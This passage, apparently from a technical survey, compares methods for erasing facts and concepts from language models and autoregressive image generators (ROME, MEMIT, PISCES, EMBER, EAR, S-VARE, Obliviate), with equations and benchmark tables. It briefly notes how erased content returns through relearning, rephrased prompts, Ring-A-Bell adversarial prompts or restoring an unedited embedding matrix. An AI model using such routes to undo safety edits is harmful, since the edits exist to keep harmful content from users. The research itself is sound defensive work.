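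ROME treats $W$ in one of these layers as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ for the key $k$. The key $k_*$ is the set of activations at the subject's last token. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, gradient descent then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output. The final step solves for the matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise changes as little as possible:

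$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

where $C$ sums $kk^\top$ over the keys of a large sample of ordinary text. As with UCE, another subject whose key overlaps with $k_*$ receives part of the same shift.

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), changes thousands and spreads the edits over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME requires the new value to be stored exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the sum of squared errors over all new and protected facts. That sum has the same form as UCE's, with keys in place of text encodings, so one closed-form solution covers all the edits in a batch.

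### Why rewriting facts does not remove a concept

Each key represents a subject, and each edit changes one fact that the model recalls about that subject. The MEMIT paper notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) points out that removing uranium this way would mean listing every relation in which the model knows it. Even a complete list of facts about uranium would miss facts that involve uranium but are stored under other subjects, such as what fuels a reactor.

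Making many edits also damages the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited 2,000 facts one after another in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously under both ROME and MEMIT.

A language model can retain the old answer even after a successful edit. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that content deleted with ROME and MEMIT was still accessible through rephrased questions and in the model's activations.

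### Editing methods tested as unlearning methods

An editing method becomes an unlearning method if the new answer contains no information. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used refusals such as "I don't know" as the new answers to 40 factual questions. They scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. The unedited Llama-2-7B scored 0.82. After ROME, the model scored 0.01 on the removed questions but only 0.04 on the retained ones, so it could barely answer either. AlphaEdit, a version of MEMIT that allows only changes with no effect on a set of protected keys, scored 0.08 on the removed questions and 0.69 on the retained ones. Gradient difference scored 0.30 and 0.62. Rewording the removed questions raised AlphaEdit's score only to 0.14.

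These results are for facts the model learned in its original training. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented contracts and then applied AlphaEdit, the score on retained questions fell from 1.00 to 0.25. ROME and MEMIT did much better when five questions shared one edit and one refusal, probably because making fewer edits changed the weights less.

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off on TOFU, the test with invented authors. They edited Llama-2-7B to answer "dummy" to every question about a tenth of those authors. By TOFU's statistical test, the ROME-edited model was indistinguishable from one never trained on that tenth, but its utility was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for that reference model. With longer target answers, such as a plausible wrong answer, the edited model failed to answer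 many questions at all.

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the traces of the old answer as well. It redirects each forgotten fact to the end-of-text token and requires the layer's new output to be orthogonal to its old one. For small numbers of facts, a closed-form solution multiplies $W$ by a matrix that deletes the old answers' directions. The matrix deletes them for every input, including harmless ones, so this approach suits only short lists. For 1,000 facts, Lin and colleagues used gradient descent to find a change to add to $W$. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B on CounterFact, a standard set of editable facts. The first two columns show the average probability of the original answer.

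| Method | Original question | Reworded question | Accuracy on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| ROME | 21.9% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| MEMIT | 13.8% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0% | 5.1% | 12.4% |

AlphaEdit almost eliminated the answer to the original question, but the answer kept half its probability when the question was reworded. ZeroUnlearn removed more but also damaged more of the neighbouring facts. On a second dataset, ZsRE, ZeroUnlearn lowered the probability of the original answers only from 33.8% to 25.3%. ROME had almost no effect here, whereas it ruined the model in the two earlier studies. The studies edited different targets and applied the edits differently, so ROME's results are hard to interpret without those details.

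### PISCES: editing the features inside neurons

Gur-Arieh and colleagues edit the concept itself instead of a list of facts. Their method, PISCES, changes the output vectors $v_i$ of MLP neurons. Deleting whole neurons would be too crude, because one neuron often contributes to several unrelated subjects and one subject often involves many neurons. PISCES therefore splits each output vector into finer features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that CRISP also uses:

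$$v_i \approx \sum_f m_{i,f}\, w_f$$

Here $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $m_{i,f}$ is the amount of that feature in neuron $i$. The autoencoder was trained on the outputs of MLP layers, but it can also split a single neuron's vector into features because a layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' vectors.

The edit then takes four steps:

1. To find the concept's features, the program multiplies each $w_f$ by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores. It keeps features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens belong to the concept. A person checks the selection. For Greek culture, the researchers kept a feature with the tokens "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece" but rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians" and "Egyptians". They also dropped any feature whose removal clearly lowered the MMLU score.
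2. The program selects neurons in which $m_{i,f}$ reaches a set fraction $\tau$ of the feature's largest value in any neuron. Editing every neuron would do more harm, since the autoencoder reconstructs each vector with a small error and the errors add up.
3. In the selected neurons, it replaces the concept's coefficient with $-\mu$ times that largest value. The other coefficients stay the same.
4. It recomputes $v_i$ from the new coefficients and writes the result into $W$.

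Suppose a neuron has a coefficient of 0.8 for a Hogwarts feature and 0.5 for a castle feature, and the largest Hogwarts coefficient in any neuron is 1.0. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 10$, the Hogwarts coefficient becomes $-10$ and the castle coefficient stays at 0.5. When the neuron fires, it now makes words about Hogwarts much less likely. PISCES pushes the coefficient well past zero, much as ESD's negative guidance does, so the feature's direction remains in the weights with its sign reversed.

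The experiments covered eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium, and tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and concept. Another language model judged the edited model's answers to open questions. The researchers also tested relearning, the return of removed knowledge after a little further training. They filtered out sentences that answered the test questions from texts about the concept, then fine-tuned each edited model on the remaining text. If the model can then answer those questions again, the knowledge probably survived the edit. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's score.

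| Model | Method | Concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
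| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On both Llama and Gemma, PISCES removed only slightly more of the concept than the best competing method, and the differences are within the margins of error. RMU preserved other knowledge about as well as PISCES on Llama. The clear advantage of PISCES is that the removed concept is harder to relearn, although the edited models still regained more than half their original accuracy. MEMIT matched PISCES's resistance to relearning on Gemma, but the model lost about half its ability to follow instructions.

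The results varied with the quality of the features. The autoencoder had only general nuclear features for uranium, and the edited Gemma kept 37% of its accuracy on that topic. For golf, which had clean features, it kept 4%. Removing guns required 17 features and lowered the MMLU score to 85% of its original value. Even thoroughly removed concepts could be relearned. After relearning, accuracy on golf returned to 77%, while accuracy on Harry Potter rose only from 4.5% to 32%.

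Models edited with PISCES often give fluent but wrong answers. When asked for the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, the edited Gemma named choline instead of THC. Users may find it harder to notice the missing knowledge in such an answer than in the reply from an ELM-edited model, which treated a question about golf as a riddle.

Later multiple-choice tests showed that some knowledge of a concept remained after editing with PISCES. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) applied the method to eight concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 5.3% on open questions, but only from 86.2% to 51.5% on questions with four answer choices, so the model could often select a correct answer that it no longer produced.

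### EMBER: cleaning the token embeddings

Before the first layer, a language model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The entry for "Hogwarts" may already link it to wizards and schools, and the edits to MLP layers don't change that entry. Suslik and colleagues developed EMBER to remove such links. It works alone or with another method.

EMBER starts with 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones from Wikipedia. It collects the embeddings of all their tokens as the columns of a matrix $A$ and approximates it as

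$$A \approx ZY$$

The columns of $Z$ are directions that several tokens share, and $Y$ records how much of each direction each token contains. The algorithm alternates between solving for $Z$ and solving for $Y$. Each time it updates $Y$, it keeps only the largest 1% of coefficients for each direction, which ties every direction to a small group of tokens.

To qualify as a concept feature, a direction must have coefficients at least twice as large, on average, for tokens found only in the concept sentences as for those found only in the neutral ones. A language model then describes the feature's tokens without knowing the concept, and in a second step judges whether that description fits it. On average, 1.7 features per concept passed on Gemma-2-2B and 2.6 on Llama-3.1-8B. EMBER subtracts them from the embedding $e_t$ of each affected token:

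$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

where $F$ is the set of concept features. At $\delta = 1$, this removes exactly the part that the factorisation found, but larger values often worked better. The edit changed at most 86 embeddings on Gemma and 174 on Llama, less than 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with RMU, with CRISP and with SNMF, their own MLP edit. SNMF factorises the activations of MLP neurons in a similar way and removes the concept's directions from both the input and output weights. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over 18 concepts. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

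| Method | Multiple choice | After relearning | Open questions | Similar subjects, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.4% | – | 67.1% | 92.4% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 4.2% | 78.0% |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 8.1% | 81.6% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 76.6% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 10.8% | 79.2% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 6.7% | 76.4% |

With SNMF and EMBER together, relearning brought accuracy back to only 35%, compared with 70% for RMU and 76% for CRISP. In a repeat on five concepts, accuracy after relearning was 68% for RMU, 74% for CRISP, 54% for SNMF alone and 41% for SNMF with EMBER, so changing the MLP method mattered at least as much as adding the embedding edit. On Gemma, accuracy after relearning was slightly lower with CRISP and EMBER (42%) than with SNMF and EMBER (about 44%).

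Still, editing only the embeddings with EMBER reduced multiple-choice accuracy on Llama from 84.4% to 45.8%. Random noise of the same size, added to the same tokens' embeddings, reduced it only to 76.9%, so the concept depends on particular directions in these embeddings. After an edit to the MLP layers alone, those directions probably let the model relearn the concept faster in further training, because the names' embeddings still carry many of their old associations.

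The experiment doesn't prove that the remaining knowledge is gone. The edit may instead stop the model from recognising the concept's name, so that facts in later layers survive but are not retrieved. For example, the edited Gemma could still discuss Prince Harry but requested more context when asked for the main character in Harry Potter. EMBER also edits only the embeddings of tokens from English text, so the same question in another language may use embeddings that it didn't change.

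Someone with the model file could also undo EMBER's edit to Gemma by copying back an unedited matrix. Gemma normally uses one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score the next word, but EMBER edits only the input copy because changing the output copy severely damaged the generated text. The relearning test didn't include this attack.

### Choosing between training and direct editing

Training suits subjects that are easier to illustrate with texts than to name. RMU and ELM can train on a collection of virology papers, while PISCES needs features that match the subject and failed to find them even for uranium. PISCES and EMBER were tested on encyclopedia topics, which have much clearer boundaries than a skill such as planning a cyberattack. Training also works on any open model, whereas PISCES needs a sparse autoencoder for every MLP layer it edits. EMBER doesn't need one because it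 computes its features directly from the embeddings.

Direct editing is a better choice for a well-defined concept with distinctive names, especially if further fine-tuning is a risk. A developer can also inspect the chosen features and tokens before changing any weights. EMBER finds a concept's features in 7 to 18 seconds and uses about 1 GB of working memory, compared with 26 to 45 GB for RMU's training. For a short list of single facts, AlphaEdit or ZeroUnlearn may be enough. The approaches also combine well. On Llama, RMU with EMBER had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on the removed concepts and preserved similar subjects better than RMU alone. The drawback was a small rise in correct answers to open questions.

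Reworded, reversed and multiple-choice questions reveal when an edit is too narrow, as they do with training. The ROME paper calls this fault overfitting to the edited statement. Rapid relearning of the concept is another warning sign, even when no direct question elicits it.

Like training, an edit can harm related subjects if it is too broad. It can also harm ordinary uses of the concept's words. After SNMF and EMBER removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Such failures were most common for words that rarely occur outside the concept. In more severe cases, the model gives the same new answer for unrelated subjects, or its scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU fall. An edit can also be too narrow and too broad at once. In the PISCES comparison, AlphaEdit left Llama with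 74% of its accuracy on the concepts it was meant to remove, but lowered its MMLU score by a fifth.

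## Removing a concept from image generators that predict tokens in sequence

An autoregressive image generator builds a picture one token at a time, the way a language model builds a sentence. It does not revise a token after choosing it, whereas a diffusion model can still change any part of the picture in its last steps.

The tokens come from a separate network, the tokenizer, which divides an image into patches and replaces each patch with an entry from a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors. Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that can also answer questions about images, has a codebook of 16,384 entries and represents a picture as a grid of 24 × 24 tokens, according to *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026). The model predicts these 576 tokens row by row from the top left, and a decoder turns the finished grid into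 pixels. With $c$ for the prompt and $x_k$ for the token at position $k$, the probability of a picture is

$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} P(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c)$$

As in a language model, there are no text-only matrices for UCE to rewrite.

Next-scale models work from coarse to fine instead. Infinity, a family of such models with open weights, begins with a single token for the whole picture, then predicts a 2 × 2 grid, and continues through ever finer grids, ten in all for a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. It predicts all the tokens of one grid at once. Each grid $r_i$ corrects the sum of the coarser ones, so the picture after $k$ scales is

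$$f_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{upsample}(\text{lookup}(r_i))$$

An Infinity token is a string of bits, and the model predicts each bit separately. Unlike Janus-Pro, Infinity receives the prompt through cross-attention. It also averages the prompt's encoding into the starting token, so the prompt enters the model by two routes.

### What breaks when ESD is carried over

Both kinds of generator normally run with classifier-free guidance, so they can make the two predictions that ESD compares. Here the predictions are logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Writing $z^*$ for the original model's logits, negative guidance becomes

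$$z_{\text{target}} = z^*_{\text{without}} - \eta\,(z^*_{\text{with}} - z^*_{\text{without}})$$

Take a codebook of only three tokens: a piece of red soft-drink label, a piece of plain glass and a piece of blue background. With the prompt, the logits at some position are (2, 1, 0). Without it, they are (1, 1, 1), so all three tokens are equally likely. The difference is (1, 0, −1), and at a strength of $\eta = 2$ the target is

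$$(1, 1, 1) - 2\,(1, 0, -1) = (-1, 1, 3)$$

After softmax, the probability of the label falls from about 67% to 2%, and glass falls from 24% to 12%. Background, which the prompt had made the least likely token, rises from 9% to 87%.

This arithmetic works only if both predictions are about the same picture. In a diffusion model they are, because ESD gives the network one noisy image and changes only the prompt. An autoregressive model run separately with and without the prompt produces two sequences that soon have little in common. Suppose the promptless run has drawn a sky and gives logits of (0, 0, 5) at the same position. The target becomes (−4, −2, 15), which puts almost all the probability on blue background, regardless of what belongs there in the picture with the bottle. In *Obliviate*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) used separate runs to try to remove the Coca-Cola brand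 from a model called Liquid. The model lost its general ability to draw before the brand disappeared.

A bad prediction also does more lasting damage than in a diffusion model, because every later token depends on it and the model must continue an image unlike those it was trained on. Next-scale models have the same problem, since an error in a coarse grid spreads to every finer one.

Most tokens in a picture of a bottle on a table show the table, the wall or the light. Training on all of these tokens equally also changes how the model generates tables and walls. The tokens that show the bottle have many near-duplicates in the codebook. If training makes one token for a patch of the bottle's red label unlikely, the model can use another that looks almost the same.

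### EAR: training on windows of tokens

In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first ported ESD directly to Janus-Pro and applied it to randomly chosen patches. This damaged the images and barely generalised. After they removed "nudity", prompts containing "naked" still produced nude images. They attribute this to Janus-Pro's language model, which separates related words more finely than Stable Diffusion's text encoder does.

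EAR trains on many pairs of prompts, where one prompt names the concept and the other replaces it with something harmless. For objects and styles, several language models wrote the pairs, and an image classifier checked the pictures generated from them. It discarded a pair if the original prompt's picture didn't show the concept or the replacement's picture still did.

A frozen copy of Janus-Pro processes the harmless prompt, and the copy in training processes the prompt with the concept. EAR compares the internal vectors $h_t$ from which the two copies predict each image token, and adds up the differences over a window $W$ of neighbouring tokens:

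$$\mathcal{L}_W = \sum_{t \in W} \|h_t^{\text{edited}} - h_t^{\text{harmless}}\|^2$$

Training updates the model once per window, so that no single token can pull the model away from that token's neighbours. If the window loss $\mathcal{L}_W$ is below 0.05, the program discards the update, assuming that the window is unrelated to the concept. Fan and colleagues also describe an ESD-style objective with negative guidance, but their formula for the window loss includes only the distance to the harmless prediction.

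The best window length was 100 tokens (about four rows of Janus-Pro's grid) for nudity, 48 (two rows) for churches and 24 (one row) for Van Gogh's style. Fan and colleagues suggest that larger concepts need longer windows and that styles need finer updates. Size alone does not explain why a painting style, which covers the whole canvas, worked best with the shortest window. A developer has to search for the best length again for each new concept. Fan and colleagues chose to train five layers because training four was too weak and training eight or ten damaged unrelated concepts.

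The edit takes only 50 training steps. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, a classifier recognised a church in 11% of the pictures meant to show one and Van Gogh's style in 8% of those meant to show it, both down from 100%. On 1,539 prompts that hint at nudity, the number of pictures with nudity fell from 888 to 382.

EAR worsened image quality as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference collection. Lower is better. FID rose from 25.37 to 29.63 when EAR targeted churches, to 32.33 for Van Gogh and to 50.42 for nudity. Targeting nudity therefore nearly doubled FID, while removing just over half of the nude pictures.

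Even the detection rates can be misleading. Janus-Pro generated the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, for many of the oddly worded nudity prompts before and after the edit. A nudity detector classifies this picture as clean, but the model may have failed to interpret the prompt.

### VARE and S-VARE: borrowing tokens from a clean run

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Safety Gap*, ported concept removal directly to Infinity-2B. They trained the edited model, scale by scale, to respond to "a small church in a forest" as the original responds to "a small cabin in a forest". Each model continued from its own coarser tokens, so small mismatches at one scale became input to the next, and the pictures collapsed.

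VARE, their framework for training, gives both models the same earlier tokens. The original model first generates the picture of the cabin, and both models then predict each scale from that picture's coarser grids:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VARE}} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\big\|P_\theta(r_i \mid r^{\text{clean}}_{<i}, c_{\text{concept}}) - P^*(r_i \mid r^{\text{clean}}_{<i}, c_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2$$

Because only the prompt differs between the two inputs, the edited model has to change its response to the word "church" and little else. Zhong and colleagues also tried giving the edited model the church picture's tokens. This reduced the collapse but did not prevent it, because those tokens still differed too much from the target.

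S-VARE adds a bit-level loss that uses the original model's prediction for the clean prompt as the correct value of each bit. A bit counts as wrong if the edited model gives the correct value a probability below one half. The loss skips any token with fewer than a quarter of its bits wrong, or fewer than eight when a token has 32 bits. Infinity can tolerate such errors because training with up to 30% of the bits flipped at random taught it to correct earlier mistakes. A preservation loss keeps the edited model's predictions for clean prompts close to the original's.

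Training takes 500 steps on 50 pairs of prompts and changes the cross-attention and feed-forward layers. Zhong and colleagues also ran the older methods inside VARE for their comparison, because the pictures collapsed otherwise. The first three columns show how often a classifier recognised the object or style.

| Method | Church | Other objects | Van Gogh's style | FID after removing churches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
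| Unedited | 94.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 31.1 |
| UCE | 92.8% | 71.2% | 68.2% | 33.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.8% | 58.1% | 16.2% | 34.9 |
| S-VARE | 4.4% | 75.7% | 8.2% | 31.5 |

With shared tokens, ESD-x removes churches as well as S-VARE does but loses far more of the other objects. UCE hardly works, even though Infinity has the cross-attention matrices that UCE edits. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Infinity's text encoder and transformer are robust to small changes in how a word is encoded, so the model still recovers the meaning.

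Training without the two new losses left 9.8% of churches recognisable, with 68.9% accuracy on other objects. Adding the filtered loss improved these figures to 4.1% and 73.5%, and then adding the preservation loss raised accuracy on other objects to 75.7%. When S-VARE removed ten object classes together, the classifier still recognised them in 3.7% of images on average, and FID rose to 34.2.

The nudity test used Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts that other researchers had optimised to make edited diffusion models produce nude pictures. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 75.9% to 7.4%. The filter had little effect here at its normal setting, since training on every token without it gave 7.2%, with slightly worse image quality. A stricter filter, which kept only tokens with at least half their bits wrong, let 21.7% of the prompts succeed.

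### Disagreement over S-VARE and over the right scale

Other teams have found S-VARE much weaker. In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from the paper's description and applied it to Infinity-8B. Human judges saw nudity in 97.7% of the original model's pictures and in 80.9% after S-VARE. When the concept to be removed was churches, a classifier still recognised 88% of them, down from 97%. The Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded slightly more often than before the edit. General image quality did not suffer, which suggests that the edit barely changed the model.

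*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on the same 8B model. S-VARE reduced nudity detections over 4,703 prompts from 211 to 82 and raised FID only from 29.32 to 30.14. Zhong and colleagues had tested only the 2B model. The larger model may be harder to edit, or the settings may not transfer, but nobody has yet run the same code on both sizes to find out.

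Both later papers propose methods based on where in the sequence a concept enters the image. Yang and colleagues measured Infinity's attention to the word "nude" at each scale. Nearly all of it fell on the first token, which covers the whole image, so their method, SACE, applies the erasing loss only at the first scale. SACE also penalises predictions that become too uncertain, because pushing away from a concept can flatten the logits, and the model then picks tokens almost at random.

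SACE lowered the share of pictures that people judged nude to 17.5%, and recognition of Van Gogh's style from 64% to 8%, with no loss in general image quality. But the classifier still recognised 65% of the churches after removal. A concept that is decided early can still be hard to remove early, because the same token also carries information about the rest of the scene.

Jiang and colleagues likewise traced 94.7% of the concept signal to the first two scales. However, when they used scale alone to choose which parts of the model's computation to train, 159 nudity detections remained and FID rose to 48.24. Using layer, scale and grid position together left 75 detections and an FID of 29.90. Training these parts took 6 minutes, compared with 35 for the whole model.

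*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the first two scales untouched, because changing them rearranges the whole composition. It corrects Infinity-2B's output at run time by replacing selected logits at the third to eighth scales, where the grid is fine enough to separate a body from the background. On 931 prompts, it cut detections of nude body parts from 1,042 to 182, compared with 296 for an adapted ESD-x and 646 for an adapted UCE. A run-time correction can be this precise because it works on one picture at a time, whereas a weight edit has to suit every picture.

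### Obliviate: one prefix, whole rollouts and full distributions

Obliviate returns to the patch-by-patch models and keeps ESD's negative guidance. The original model first generates a complete picture of the concept, such as a Coca-Cola bottle. The program then runs that sequence through the original model twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Both predictions at position $k$ therefore build on the same prefix, the tokens $\hat{x}_{<k}$ of the bottle picture:

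$$z_{\text{target}}^{(k)} = z^*(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(z^*(\hat{x}_{<k}, c) - z^*(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing)\big)$$

ELM also uses a shared prefix, placing its expert and novice sentences before the same passage. With a shared prefix, the difference between the logits isolates what the prompt contributes at that point. Even when half a bottle has already been drawn, the model without a prompt tends to continue towards something more neutral, while the model with the prompt keeps drawing the brand.

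VARE and Obliviate both share tokens, but VARE takes them from the picture without the concept, while Obliviate takes them from the picture that contains it. Obliviate therefore trains the edited model to steer away from the concept after it has begun to appear. Obliviate also needs only a phrase for the concept, rather than pairs of prompts.

Shakibania and colleagues train on the whole rollout at once. A transformer can compute its predictions for every position of a known sequence in a single pass, so one 1,024-token picture from Liquid provides 1,024 comparisons for each update. With whole rollouts, the Coca-Cola brand began to disappear within 20 steps, whereas it still appeared after 40 steps when they updated on one token at a time.

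The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over all positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{target}}^{(k)} \,\|\, p_\theta^{(k)}\big)$$

In the example with three tokens, this moves the edited model towards probabilities of 2%, 12% and 87%. An ordinary cross-entropy loss on a single chosen token would move it towards 100% for that token and 0% for the others. Matching the distribution lowers the probabilities of all the similar-looking pieces of red label together and allows several acceptable replacements.

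The KL loss also handles tokens unrelated to the concept. Where the prompt makes no difference, the two sets of logits are equal, so the target is the original prediction. The loss for these tokens starts at zero because the edited model starts as a copy of the original. EAR needs a threshold to get a similar effect.

Shakibania and colleagues tested Obliviate on Liquid, Janus-Pro and Emu3-Gen, which uses 4,096 tokens per picture. All the edits are low-rank adapters. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector still found the concept. I2P is a collection of prompts from real users. The FID scores are for the model after nudity removal. Negative prompting is a run-time correction that replaces the empty prompt with the concept's name.

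| Model | Version | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, I2P | Gore | Coca-Cola | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Unedited | 91.58 | 17.83 | 87.65 | 94.60 | 14.24 |
| | Negative prompting | 35.79 | 7.73 | 66.19 | 73.56 | 16.24 |
| | Obliviate | 3.15 | 5.26 | 39.06 | 5.22 | 15.41 |
| Emu3-Gen | Unedited | 82.10 | 7.73 | 86.94 | 98.74 | 12.14 |
| | Negative prompting | 24.21 | 3.43 | 62.25 | 58.09 | 15.80 |
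| | Obliviate | 11.57 | 1.18 | 56.78 | 4.14 | 15.33 |
| Janus-Pro | Unedited | 55.79 | 14.39 | 94.74 | 87.77 | 12.39 |
| | Negative prompting | 18.95 | 10.74 | 90.89 | 63.31 | 13.74 |
| | EAR | 11.58 | 6.02 | 88.06 | 85.61 | 31.63 |
| | Obliviate | 1.05 | 5.15 | 77.83 | 0.18 | 12.31 |

On Janus-Pro, Obliviate removed more nudity than EAR on three of four prompt sets and left FID unchanged. EAR raised FID from 12.39 to 31.63, which is in line with the doubling reported in its own paper using different reference images. The nudity comparison is the fairest, because Shakibania and colleagues used the weights released by EAR's developers. They trained EAR themselves for gore and Coca-Cola. Its near-total failure on Coca-Cola may be partly due to their settings, because EAR depends heavily on the window length.

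The Ring-A-Bell percentages are all consistent with a set of 95 pictures, so the drop on Liquid would be from 87 pictures to three. That is a large effect, but a difference of one or two percentage points between settings would be only one or two pictures.

Coca-Cola was the clearest success. The researchers first checked the pictures by a vote among three vision-language models, then repeated the test with Google's Gemini 3 Flash because the three models can be unreliable at judging logos. Gemini found the logo in 1% to 3% of the pictures from the three edited models. Ordinary fine-tuning on pictures without the brand did well on Liquid, where the logo remained in 14.21% of pictures, but on Emu3-Gen it remained in 64.03%.

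### Loss, strength and wording

Shakibania and colleagues tested the choice of loss by training Liquid with cross-entropy instead of KL divergence and keeping everything else the same. Nudity detection rose from 3.15% to 5.26% on Ring-A-Bell and fell slightly on I2P. FID (lower is better) differed more, at 23.24 with cross-entropy and 15.41 with KL divergence, so the main benefit of KL divergence is that it limits damage to the rest of the model.

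It is unclear whether the same holds for next-scale models. Zhong and colleagues tried KL divergence as the erasing loss on Infinity and got severe artefacts and blocks of colour. They think it constrains the model too tightly and disrupts its ability to correct wrong bits. But in the same test they also replaced the KL divergence in their preservation loss with cross-entropy, so either change could have caused the damage.

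The right strength varied widely between models. The researchers used $\eta = 1$ for Emu3-Gen, 2 for Liquid and mostly 10 for Janus-Pro. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 2 on Emu3-Gen cut the detection rate on Ring-A-Bell from 11.57% to 5.26% but raised FID from 15.33 to 25.62. On Liquid, raising $\eta$ from 2 to 4 made little difference to removal, and FID rose slowly.

The wording of the concept mattered even more. For nudity, a list of five related terms worked better than the single word. On Emu3-Gen, average detection over four prompt sets was 4.76% with the list and 27.78% with the word alone. For Coca-Cola, the name worked better than a description. The phrase "Coca-Cola logo" reduced detection on Emu3-Gen to 4.14%, but a description of the white handwritten script on a red background left it at 91.19%. A broad subject needs several terms to cover its range, but a brand name is enough because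 the model already associates it with the right picture. EAR's difficulty with "nudity" and "naked" fits this pattern.

### Where Obliviate falls short

Gore was much harder to remove than nudity or a logo. The detection rate for Janus-Pro fell only from 94.74% to 77.83%, and more than half of Emu3-Gen's pictures were still gory. The detector also responds to disturbing content other than blood, so some remaining detections may be of content the edit did not target. Even so, a developer could not rely on this edit to keep violent pictures out of a product.

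Obliviate was not the best method for every style either. On Emu3-Gen, it lowered the pictures' similarity to a description of Van Gogh's style from 27.32 to 22.87, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 21.73.

Removal became less effective when more than two concepts were removed at once. Shakibania and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of five object classes on Janus-Pro and merged them. The detector found none of the removed objects with one or two classes, but the average detection rate rose to 12.20% with three, 25.05% with four and 47.56% with five. The merging may have caused this more than the training did, since S-VARE removed ten classes from Infinity with little loss, and MACE needed a special procedure to combine its adapters. FID stayed stable throughout, but the score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right number,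 colour and position, fell from 79.38 to about 75.

The same experiment tested whether Janus-Pro could still recognise objects in photographs, since it uses the same layers to read and draw pictures. Its score on this test, POPE, hardly changed from 87.83. This suggests that the edit does little harm to the model's general utility, but also that a model may still recognise an object it no longer draws.

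No one has yet attacked these edits with prompts optimised against the edited model. Ring-A-Bell's prompts target diffusion models, and Shakibania and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work. They also did not test whether further fine-tuning would bring the concepts back.

Shakibania and colleagues note that autoregressive image generation is less mature than diffusion, and that the need for removal methods designed for it may remain narrow if diffusion keeps its lead. The main reason to expect wider use of autoregressive generators is the appeal of a single model that handles both text and images.

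## Removing a person or concept from a model that reads images and text

After Obliviate's edits, Janus-Pro could still recognise objects in photographs. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in text, so an edit often has to remove recognition itself. For example, someone may want a model to stop naming them from a photograph, or to stop telling strangers where they were born.

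### Three parts and two routes

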